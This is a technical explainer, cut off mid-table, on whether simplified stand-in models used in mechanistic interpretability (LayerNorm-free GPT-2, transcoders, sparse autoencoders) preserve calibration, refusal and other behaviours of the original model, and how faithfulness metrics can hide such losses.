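# Do Simplified Stand-In Models Used for Interpretability Keep Calibration, Refusal and Other Safety-Relevant Behaviours?

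## What a stand-in model is and what can go missing

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do and how they combine to produce its outputs. A large language model has too many interacting parts to follow directly, so researchers often build a simpler version, called a stand-in model, and study that instead. The original model is the trained model they want to understand. A stand-in model might lack one kind of layer, have some layers replaced with more readable ones, or contain only the few parts that matter for a single task.

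Researchers who study a stand-in model assume that what they find also holds for the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption and found that simplified models agreed well with the originals on familiar inputs but less well on unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for safety work because the behaviours of most interest, such as refusing a dangerous request or giving a low probability to a doubtful answer, can change in a stand-in with little effect on the usual measures of agreement.

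### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at each position is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. In symbols, layer $\ell$ does this:

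$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The stream is a plain sum, but it is hard to take apart because so many neurons share its dimensions. By Elhage and colleagues' count, the first half of a 50-layer transformer contains about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Models seem to represent more features (properties such as "this text is in French") than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and Shi, Li and colleagues survey it in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). If models do work this way, looking at one coordinate of the stream will rarely reveal anything.

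Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads. For every token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then copies a weighted mixture of their contents to that token's position. The copied content is a linear function of the stream, which makes it easy to analyse. The weights are harder to analyse because they are computed from products between pairs of token vectors. A softmax then turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that sum to one, so each weight depends on all the others.

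Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. An MLP layer maps the position's vector into a larger space, typically four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting neurons, and maps the result back to the original size. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis, partly because they had had much less success understanding them.

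LayerNorm rescales a token's vector before a layer uses it, and once more before the output:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in that vector, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. Researchers can fold everything except the division by $\sigma$ into the weights of neighbouring layers. The division has to stay because $\sigma$ differs from token to token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the effects of components therefore no longer simply add up, since each component's effect depends on everything else in the stream and each component affects almost every later one through $\sigma$.

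The last step is the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final vector into one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The unembedding is linear and causes little difficulty itself, but the final LayerNorm comes just before it and can scale all the logits up or down together. For example, two candidate tokens with logits 2 and 1 get probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Doubling both logits changes the probabilities to about 88% and 12%, so the model prefers the same token but is much more confident in it.

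### Four kinds of stand-in

Many stand-ins build on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation vector (the numbers at some point inside the model) from a few features in a large dictionary. Its encoder maps the vector $h$ to a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and its decoder adds up the directions of the features with nonzero entries to give the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$, where the second term penalises having many active features. These features are often easier to name than neurons are. An SAE shows what the activations at one point contain, but not how a layer produced them.

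The most direct way to build a stand-in is to remove an awkward component and retrain the model until it works again. Baroni and colleagues did this with LayerNorm in the GPT-2 family. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed value, its average, one block at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements because changing every block at once broke it beyond repair. A fine-tuned simplification like this is a complete language model that runs on any text, but it is a different model from the original because fine-tuning can shift every weight.

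A learned replacement is a new component trained to imitate part of the original model and swapped in for it, leaving the rest unchanged. The usual choice for an MLP layer is a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the layer's output from its input and so covers the computation that an SAE skips. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can contribute to the outputs of their own MLP layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP layer with the CLT, without correcting its mistakes, gives a full replacement model, in which errors can build up from layer to layer. To study a single prompt closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which adds back what the CLT got wrong as unexplained error terms and holds attention and normalization at their original values. By construction, this model reproduces the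 original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is good.

Freezing attention means recording the attention weights from a run of the original model and reusing them as constants. For that one prompt, attention then routes information in a fixed way, and the softmax no longer has to be computed. The stand-in can show what moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. Other researchers replace the softmax with a simpler rule that works on every prompt, such as linear attention. Friedman and colleagues tried a rule that puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token.

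Finally, a researcher can prune away the parts of a model that a task does not need, leaving a circuit, which is a subset of the model's parts and the connections between them. Pruning usually replaces each discarded part's activation with a constant, often its average over ordinary text. Circuits in ordinary models tend to be large, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained new transformers with most weights forced to zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest). They then pruned these models for simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. A model trained separately like this has no original to match, so Gao and colleagues also tried linking sparse models to existing dense ones with "bridges", which are learned maps that translate between the two models' activations.

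### Study for its own sake, and use as a proxy

Plenty of good work on simplified models makes no claim about any other model. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers to learn what attention heads can do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses weight-sparse transformers to test whether single weights can have a readable meaning. The findings about these models remain true even if a commercial chatbot behaves differently. Elhage and colleagues expected some of their ideas to carry over to larger models, but treated that as a separate question that would require studying those models.

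A researcher who uses a stand-in as a proxy examines the stand-in and reports the result as a fact about the original. Baroni and colleagues offer their LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models either for study in their own right or as proxies for the originals. They advise caution when using the models as proxies, because their internals are similar but not identical to those of the originals.

Only the proxy use requires faithfulness, and it can require two sorts. Output faithfulness is how closely the stand-in's outputs match the original's on a given set of inputs. Mechanistic faithfulness is whether the stand-in produces those outputs by the same internal steps. The first does not guarantee the second, since two networks can produce the same answer with different algorithms. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this among the field's open problems in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.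 Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even their local replacement model, which matches the original's every activation on a prompt, may use different mechanisms. How much faithfulness a proxy needs depends on the claim. A stand-in that works differently inside is good enough for predicting which requests the original will refuse, provided it refuses the same ones, but not for explaining the refusals.

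### Three ways a proxy can mislead

A stand-in can lose a behaviour that the original model has. For example, a researcher might take a chat model that refuses to write phishing emails, replace its MLP layers with transcoders, and check that the result still predicts ordinary text reasonably well. If the stand-in now writes the emails, the researcher can't use it to find the parts responsible for refusing. The loss of refusal is easy to notice, but a loss is much harder to notice when the researcher hopes to find nothing. Barez and colleagues give the example of an audit that finds no "deception circuits" in a stand-in, which would not show that the original has none.

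A stand-in can also gain a behaviour that the original lacks, or exaggerate one that it has. For example, a medical model might give its preferred answer a probability of about 70% on hard questions and be right about 70% of the time. If the stand-in picks the same answers but gives them a probability of 95%, someone auditing it would find dangerous overconfidence that the original does not have. Comparing only the chosen answers would miss this difference, because the answers are identical.

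A stand-in can also keep a behaviour but produce it for a different reason. Suppose both models refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog, but the original's refusal depends on features that represent an intention to harm, while the stand-in's depends on the word "poison". A team that traces the refusal in the stand-in will wrongly report that the original filters on keywords, and may wrongly predict that a rewording would get past it. Asking both models a harmless question about keeping a dog away from rat poison would reveal the difference here. Without such a test, the team has to intervene on the internals of both models and see whether they respond alike.

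### Why calibration and refusal are at particular risk

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. (Chat models can also state their confidence in words, but this is measured separately and may not agree with the probabilities.) The original model may itself be poorly calibrated. Language models usually have reasonable calibration after pretraining, the long first stage of training on broad text, but the later stages that turn them into assistants damage it, according to both *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). A faithful stand-in for an overconfident chat model should therefore be equally overconfident, and one that is better calibrated has still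 failed to preserve the original's behaviour.

Refusal means declining a request. A chat model may refuse because the request is harmful, breaks a content policy, is beyond the model's ability, or is too vague to act on. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that these kinds of refusal correspond to different directions in the model's activations, so a stand-in could plausibly keep one kind and lose another. Safety research is mostly concerned with harmful requests. The chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) refused nearly all of these when run without intervention.

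Such behaviours are rare in the web text that researchers commonly use to build and test stand-ins. As a made-up example, suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text belongs to a refusal, and the stand-in's loss (its prediction error) on that token is worse by 5, a very large increase. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, one-sixtieth of the 0.03 rise that Baroni and colleagues describe as small. Barez and colleagues similarly object that the reported fidelity of CLTs comes from short sequences like those in their training data, with too little testing on anything else.

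Developers also tend to add these behaviours late. Refusal of harmful requests comes mainly from post-training, which *DiCal* (2026) describes as refining a model that has already learned from broad datasets. A transcoder trained only on web text will have been trained on few of the activations that arise when a chat model processes a harmful request. Fine-tuning a chat model on web text so that it works without LayerNorm may also weaken the behaviours added in post-training, because it moves the weights back towards predicting web text. Baroni and colleagues' results can't show how much, because GPT-2 had no chat training and so had no trained refusals to lose.

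Sometimes the behaviour depends on the component that the researcher removed. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes entropy neurons, found in GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B, which add to the residual stream mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so the addition has little direct effect on the logits. But it makes the vector larger, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger $\sigma$ and all the logits shrink together. This makes the model less confident without changing which token is most likely. If a stand-in model replaces $\sigma$ with a constant, the neuron can still fire exactly as before, but it has almost no effect on the output.

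## Measuring how closely the outputs agree

Researchers measure output faithfulness by running the original model and the stand-in on the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities at each position. They usually reduce the comparison to one average, and the choice of average and text affects which kinds of damage they can detect.

### Comparing next-token predictions

The most common comparison uses cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

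$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3. Subtracting the original's loss from the stand-in's gives the loss difference. A difference of 0.03 means that the stand-in typically gives the correct token about 3% less probability than the original does, and a difference of 0.5 means about 39% less.

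The loss difference shows whether the stand-in predicts text as well as the original, but not whether it makes the same predictions. Two models can make different errors and have the same loss. A stand-in can even have a lower loss than the original. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Baroni and colleagues measured a loss of 3.10 for the original GPT-2 Small and 3.08 for the version without LayerNorm. The second loss was lower because they had fine-tuned that version on OpenWebText. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of removing LayerNorm, they also fine-tuned a copy that kept its LayerNorm. Its loss was 3.01, so removing LayerNorm raised the loss by about 0.07.

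KL divergence compares the two models' full sets of probabilities. If $p$ is the original's distribution at some position and $q$ is the stand-in's, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Researchers then average over positions. The result is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it is never negative, so a gain at one position can't cancel a loss at another. If the original model had written the test text itself, by sampling from its own probabilities, the expected loss difference would equal the KL divergence. On text by human authors the two can differ a lot.

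KL divergence is sensitive to confidence. If the medical model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% and its stand-in gives the same answer 95%, the KL divergence is 0.32 nats, counting all other answers as one outcome. This number doesn't show whether the stand-in is too confident or not confident enough, so calibration must be measured separately, for example with expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy).

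The order of the two models also matters. With the original first, as above, the formula weights each token by the original's probability, so it barely penalises a stand-in for making a nearly impossible token just unlikely. For example, after a harmful request the original might give a probability of one in a million to a token that would begin a compliant answer, while the stand-in gives it 1%. The KL divergence would be only about 0.01 nats, or 0.08 with the order reversed. But over 10,000 sampled answers, the stand-in would start to comply about 100 times, while the original probably never would.

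Top-1 agreement is the fraction of positions at which both models give the highest probability to the same token. Some papers report top-1 error, which is one minus this fraction. Top-1 agreement is easy to understand, but it ignores confidence, so the overconfident medical stand-in would score 100%. It also counts a swap between two tokens with probabilities of 40% and 39% as a full disagreement.

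Even a poor stand-in can score fairly high on agreement, because many tokens are easy to guess. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, with the base model it was trained from. On text written by the reasoning model, the two models had the same top choice for the next token 61% of the time, even though the base model had none of the reasoning training. Agreement of 60% or 70% is therefore weak evidence that a stand-in has kept what training added.

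### Fraction of loss recovered

A loss difference is hard to judge without something to compare it with, so papers on SAEs often convert it into a percentage. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs the model three times on the same text: once unchanged, once with the activation at a chosen site replaced by zeros, and once with it replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. Then

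$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\text{CE}_{\text{stand-in}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *SAEBench* (2025) use equivalent formulas. A stand-in that does no better than the zeros scores 0%, and one with the same loss as the original scores 100%.

Suppose the zeros give a loss of 12, the original 3 and the stand-in 3.5. The stand-in has recovered $(12-3.5)/(12-3)$, or 94%, but the remaining 0.5 nats is a large difference between language models. On OpenWebText, Baroni and colleagues measured losses of 3.10 for GPT-2 Small and 2.56 for GPT-2 XL, which has about twelve times as many parameters. A stand-in that recovers 94% may therefore be worse than the original at predicting text by nearly as much as GPT-2 Small is worse than GPT-2 XL.

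The percentage makes reconstructions look better than they are because the baseline is so bad. Replacing the whole residual stream with zeros destroys nearly everything the model has computed up to that point, so even a poor reconstruction easily does better. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report that their SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the reconstructions inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer to report the compute figure, which is much easier to interpret, but calculating it requires the losses of comparable models trained with different amounts of compute.

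Changing the baseline changes the score even when the stand-in stays the same. If the researcher in the example above had used the site's average activation instead of zeros and got a baseline loss of 7, the score would have been 88% instead of 94%. If the site were a single MLP layer whose removal raised the loss only to 4, the score would be 50%. Shi and colleagues point out that published work uses both zeros and averages, and that the resulting scores are not comparable. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing all three losses.

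### Reconstruction and replacement

All of these measures compare the output of the whole model. Researchers who replace individual layers also check whether each new layer's output matches the old one's. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call this reconstruction, and call agreement between the whole models replacement. The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

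$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\sum_i\|y_i-\hat y_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|y_i-\bar y\|^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the original layer's output at position $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the replacement's output and $\bar y$ is the original's average output. A perfect copy scores 0, and a replacement that always outputs the average scores 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski got a score above 1 on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, when they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer without any correction. Some papers divide by the squared length of the activation vector instead of the variance, which usually gives a lower score.

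FVU weights each direction in the activations by its variance, which may have little to do with its effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 features to represent the highest-variance direction at one site, although changing that direction had no real effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two features for that direction. They also describe an experiment on vectors that represent concepts, in which one component held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping in that component from another concept's vector put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 5%. A reconstruction with an FVU of 0.07 could therefore, in principle, be missing the component that most affects the output.

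A good FVU doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features either. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they had chosen. When they allowed too few features to be active at once, the trained SAE blended correlated features and had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with exactly the right features under the same limit. Measuring the effect of replacement doesn't solve this problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with half of their weights frozen at random values did only modestly worse than fully trained ones on cross-entropy loss and KL divergence.

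How well a stand-in reconstructs activations can also differ from how well it works as a replacement. Hu and colleagues built stand-ins for their reasoning model by giving each MLP layer the base model's weights and adding a small transcoder to supply the difference. One term in their training objective rewarded the new layers for working well in combination with original ones. When they left it out, the error in the activations stayed very low, but swapping groups of the new layers into the original model produced a higher KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the opposite pattern. After they trained a small linear correction, pruned neurons beat transcoders on KL divergence but not on FVU.

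A further choice is how many layers to replace at once, and what to feed them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three procedures:

- **Single-layer:** the researcher replaces one MLP layer and leaves all the others alone.
- **Clean-input:** the researcher replaces every MLP layer, but each replacement receives the activations that the original model would have supplied.
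- **Error-propagating:** the researcher replaces every MLP layer, and each replacement receives whatever the earlier ones produced, mistakes included.

A perfect copy of every layer would score about the same on all three. For an imperfect one, good single-layer results are a poor guide to how the full replacement model will behave, because only the error-propagating test runs it without help from the original. The same problem arises in image generation, where *DifFRACT* (2026) notes that a small error in each block can grow into a substantial change in the picture, since the errors pass through 16 layers and 4 rounds of refinement. The study therefore replaced all 32 MLP layers together and compared the pictures for 512 prompts. They were qualitatively the same as the original model's, though not identical.

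### What an average can hide

Even a test of the complete stand-in can miss the loss of a rare behaviour. Suppose that 1 prompt in 500 calls for a refusal, and that the stand-in fails on all of these but agrees with the original on 99% of the rest. Overall agreement is $0.99\times 499/500$, or 98.8%, compared with 99.0% if the stand-in handled refusals as well as everything else. Few researchers would investigate a gap of 0.2 percentage points, and a random test set of 50 prompts would have a 90% chance of containing no refusal prompts. Scoring the refusal prompts separately would reveal the failure, because agreement on them would be 0%.

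A mean can mislead in the opposite direction as well, by making a mostly sound stand-in look useless. Baroni and colleagues tested their models on OpenWebText, on The Pile (a larger and more varied collection of text) and on a filtered version of The Pile. The filtering removed sequences that contained tokens absent from OpenWebText. These are the mean losses for the two largest models:

| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
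|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, original | 2.66 | 2.53 | 2.43 |
| GPT-2 Large, no LayerNorm | 2.64 | 2.75 | 2.52 |
| GPT-2 XL, original | 2.56 | 2.44 | 2.37 |
| GPT-2 XL, no LayerNorm | 2.51 | 130.22 | 2.40 |

A loss of 130 is far worse than the loss of about 10.8 that a model would have if it gave all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability. Yet the median loss of the LayerNorm-free XL model on The Pile is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Baroni and colleagues traced the high mean to three sequences out of 10,000. In each, the problem starts at a formatting character (a form feed, a tab or a line break) in a combination that did not appear in fine-tuning. The losses on later tokens then climb as high as 5 million, because the model gives the correct token a probability of almost zero. This is probably because, without LayerNorm, nothing limits the size of the vector that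 reaches the unembedding, so the logits can become extremely large.

The median better reflects this model's performance on typical text, but it doesn't show that a stray tab can break the model. Percentiles don't help much either unless they are very extreme. The range that covers 99.9% of the losses ends at 48.6 for the LayerNorm-free model and 43.0 for the original, so it leaves out the losses in the millions. Someone checking a stand-in should look at the worst individual cases as well as the mean and the median.

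### How the choice of prompts decides the score

The choice of test text has a smaller effect for GPT-2 Large. On OpenWebText, the fine-tuning data, the version without LayerNorm has a slightly lower loss than the original. Its loss is 0.22 higher than the original's on The Pile and 0.08 higher on the filtered Pile. A researcher who tested only on OpenWebText would conclude that removing LayerNorm had not hurt performance.

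Agreement is especially high on prompts that leave little choice about the next token. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used replacement models built from transcoders to study how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts for an AI agent. Top-1 agreement, measured on 50 prompts for each of three tasks, averaged 97 to 99%, or two to four disagreements per 150 prompts. All the prompts followed fixed templates and ended partway through a line of structured output, and in one task the only valid continuations were add, update, delete and none. By contrast, Barez and colleagues report that a model with all its MLP layers replaced by a CLT matched the original's top prediction on only about 50% of prompts from The Pile.

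These two results involve different models and different transcoders, so the difference in prompts may not explain the whole gap. Still, Mao and colleagues can reasonably rely on the 98% figure because they analysed the same kind of prompt that they tested. The figure would be a poor reason to trust the same transcoders on open-ended conversation, and a researcher could not infer from either result how a stand-in would treat a harmful request.

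### Given text and free generation

Most of these tests run both models on existing text, so both read the same earlier tokens at every position. If the stand-in makes a bad prediction, the correct token replaces it before the next one. In use, a model reads its own output, so one odd choice changes the text on which all later choices depend, and the stand-in may drift into text unlike its training data. Even without drift, small differences add up. If each token had an independent 1% chance of differing, only 37% of 100-token answers would be identical. Many of the differences would be harmless, such as a synonym or a comma, but next-token agreement doesn't distinguish these from differences that change the answer.

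Hu and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement. One of their comparison models combined the reasoning model's attention layers with the base model's MLP layers, without any transcoders. Its top choice matched the reasoning model's on 71.5% of tokens in given text. But it showed little sign of reasoning when it wrote its own answers. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, its answers averaged about 1,700 tokens, compared with around 13,000 for the reasoning model.

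The stand-ins with transcoders did much better, with top-1 errors between 9% and 14%, and they stayed coherent over thousands of tokens. But they fell into repetitive text more often than the original. Repetition occurred in 0.2% of the original's answers, 3.3% of those from the most accurate stand-in and about 12% of those from the least accurate. On AIME, the rate was 0% for the original and 27% for the least accurate stand-in. Benchmark accuracy varied much less between the stand-ins than repetition did. Hu and colleagues suspect that the repetition mostly occurred on questions that neither the original nor the stand-in would have answered correctly.

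Testing on given text is particularly misleading for refusal. Suppose the test set contains a harmful request followed by the original's 40-token refusal, and the stand-in would have begun with "Sure" instead of "I". It gets the first token wrong, but the test then supplies the correct opening, and the rest of a sentence that begins "I can't help with" is easy to predict. The stand-in could match the remaining 39 tokens and score 97.5% on a refusal it would not have written. Researchers can detect this only by letting both models answer the request themselves and comparing what they do, as in paired tests of behaviour.

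## Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning, and the loss of calibration

The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm predict ordinary text almost as well as the originals, but Baroni and colleagues found them overconfident. These models are worth studying closely because researchers already know one way GPT-2 uses LayerNorm to control its confidence. Losing this mechanism explains only part of the overconfidence.

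### The procedure

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, noted that $\sigma$, the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides a token's vector, varies little between ordinary tokens, so a constant might work nearly as well. Heimersheim replaced $\sigma$ with a constant in one LayerNorm of GPT-2 Small at a time, fine-tuning in between, which took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The first token of a text and the end-of-text marker have a much larger $\sigma$ than other tokens, so Heimersheim gave them a separate constant and removed it towards the end of the run.

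Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from Small (124 million parameters) to XL (1.5 billion). They put a fixed number $\bar\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$ in each LayerNorm, as follows:

1. Fine-tune the unchanged model briefly on OpenWebText, for 20 steps with Small and 50 with XL. Each step uses about half a million tokens.
2. Take the LayerNorm in front of the first MLP layer, average $\sigma$ over the tokens in the current batch, and fix $\bar\sigma$ at that value. For Large and XL, use a running average over several batches instead.
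3. Fine-tune for two steps (four for Large and XL) so that the loss can settle, then do the same for the next MLP layer, and so on to the last.
4. Go through the attention layers twice. On the first pass, replace the normalization of the inputs to the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights. On the second, replace the normalization of the inputs to the values, which carry the content that the heads copy.
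5. Replace the final LayerNorm, just before the unembedding, and continue fine-tuning.

XL needs 145 replacements, the last at step 722 of 800. The loss jumped most during the MLP stage, and the exploding gradients that ruined some runs mostly appeared during the pass over the values.

To keep training stable, Baroni and colleagues also add an auxiliary term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(\sigma_t-\hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

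Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token $t$'s vector at the final LayerNorm, $\hat\sigma$ is the average over the batch (leaving out first tokens and end-of-text markers), and $\lambda$ is a small weight. The term pushes all tokens towards the same $\sigma$, so that a constant approximates their values more closely. An early version of the procedure without this term worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models.

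### The cost in prediction error

Each LayerNorm-free model has two controls: the original, and a copy fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its LayerNorm in place. These are the mean losses on OpenWebText and on the filtered version of The Pile:

| Model | OpenWebText: original | Fine-tuned copy | No LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: original | Fine-tuned copy | No LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
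| Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 | 2.79 | 2.81 | 2.88 |
| Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.54 | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 2.43 | 2.51 | 2.52 |
| XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

On the filtered Pile, the LayerNorm-free version of Large has a loss about 0.08 higher than the original's. A copy that was fine-tuned but kept its LayerNorm is already about 0.07 worse, so removing LayerNorm added only about 0.01. In Small, fine-tuning added about 0.02 and the removal about 0.06. Both increases matter for a proxy, because a shift caused by fine-tuning makes the stand-in just as different from the original.

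Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the copy. Heimersheim estimated that a loss increase of 0.05 makes GPT-2 Small about as good as a model a fifth smaller. That would matter in a commercial product, but it seems an acceptable trade for a model that is much easier to analyse.

### What became easier to analyse

The clearest gain is in direct logit attribution, which estimates a component's contribution to each logit by passing that component's output through the unembedding on its own. In an ordinary model, the estimate uses the $\sigma$ recorded during the run, even though removing the component would change $\sigma$. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the true effect of subtracting each attention head's output from the final residual stream. The average error was 49% of the average true effect in the original GPT-2 Small, 58% in the fine-tuned copy and 0% in the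 LayerNorm-free model. The error is zero in the last case because the two calculations are the same when $\sigma$ is constant.

But the estimate is exact only for the stand-in. In the original, a component can also affect the logits by changing $\sigma$, and direct logit attribution doesn't capture this effect correctly. The method is accurate in the stand-in because removing LayerNorm removed that effect. If a component acts mainly through $\sigma$ in the original, its attribution in the stand-in will correctly be close to zero, even though the component does affect the original's logits.

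Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another to see how the output changes. The approximation relies on gradients, which can cause large errors around LayerNorm, so many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's inaccuracy. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people is receiving something (for example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to"). The errors were about as large without LayerNorm as with it, so they probably come from the other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in attention and the MLP layers.

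The stand-in also processes the first token of a text differently. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of this token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Researchers had identified this extreme length as a key part of the mechanism behind attention sinks, where many heads direct a large share of their attention to the first token. In the LayerNorm-free model, the length stays between about 300 and 500, yet 45% of heads still give the first token at least 30% of their attention, compared with 55% in the original. Most of the sinks therefore survived without the feature thought to produce them, so a researcher who used this model to study how attention sinks arise in GPT-2 would probably get the wrong answer.

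### How entropy neurons control confidence

Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. This is odd, because training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is presumably doing something useful. Earlier researchers had suggested that these neurons regulate entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities:

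$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the model becomes less certain. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out how entropy neurons regulate it in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding maps about a dozen directions in it to close to zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions, so they affect the logits mainly by raising $\sigma$ at the final LayerNorm.

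Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. The softmax gives the first a probability of 0.87. If an entropy neuron doubles $\sigma$, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to 0.67. The order of the tokens is the same, but the entropy almost doubles, from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. To double $\sigma$, the neuron has to add a perpendicular vector about 1.7 times as long as the existing one, which helps explain the large weights. With a fixed $\bar\sigma$, adding the same vector leaves the logits at 4, 2 and 0.

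To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set single neurons to their average activation and measured how much the loss changed, first letting $\sigma$ respond and then holding it at its original value. Holding $\sigma$ fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. In a model without LayerNorm, $\sigma$ is always fixed.

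The neurons seem to act as a hedge. One of them slightly raises GPT-2 Small's loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model incorrectly predicted "otherapy" with high confidence after text ending in "Mes". The neuron was active and reduced the loss.

The same neuron matters most in repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice, it became very confident during the second copy. Preventing the neuron from rising above its average level in the first copy cut the entropy by up to 70%. If this carries over, a LayerNorm-free model may be much more overconfident on repeated passages than its average suggests, but establishing that would require a direct measurement.

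Some of GPT-2's control over confidence does not depend on LayerNorm. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is, moving the model's predictions towards or away from overall token frequencies. A fixed $\bar\sigma$ should not disable these neurons, because they change the logits directly.

### The measured change in calibration

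To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher records the probability that the model gave to its top choice in each of $n$ predictions, then sorts the predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by that probability. Then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of predictions in the bin that were correct and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average probability. The medical stand-in that gives its answers 95% and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.25. The formula ignores the sign of the gap, so a model that gave 45% and was right 70% of the time would score the same. It helps to report entropy alongside it.

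Baroni and colleagues give both figures for GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL:

| Model | Entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, original | 2.86 | 0.019 |
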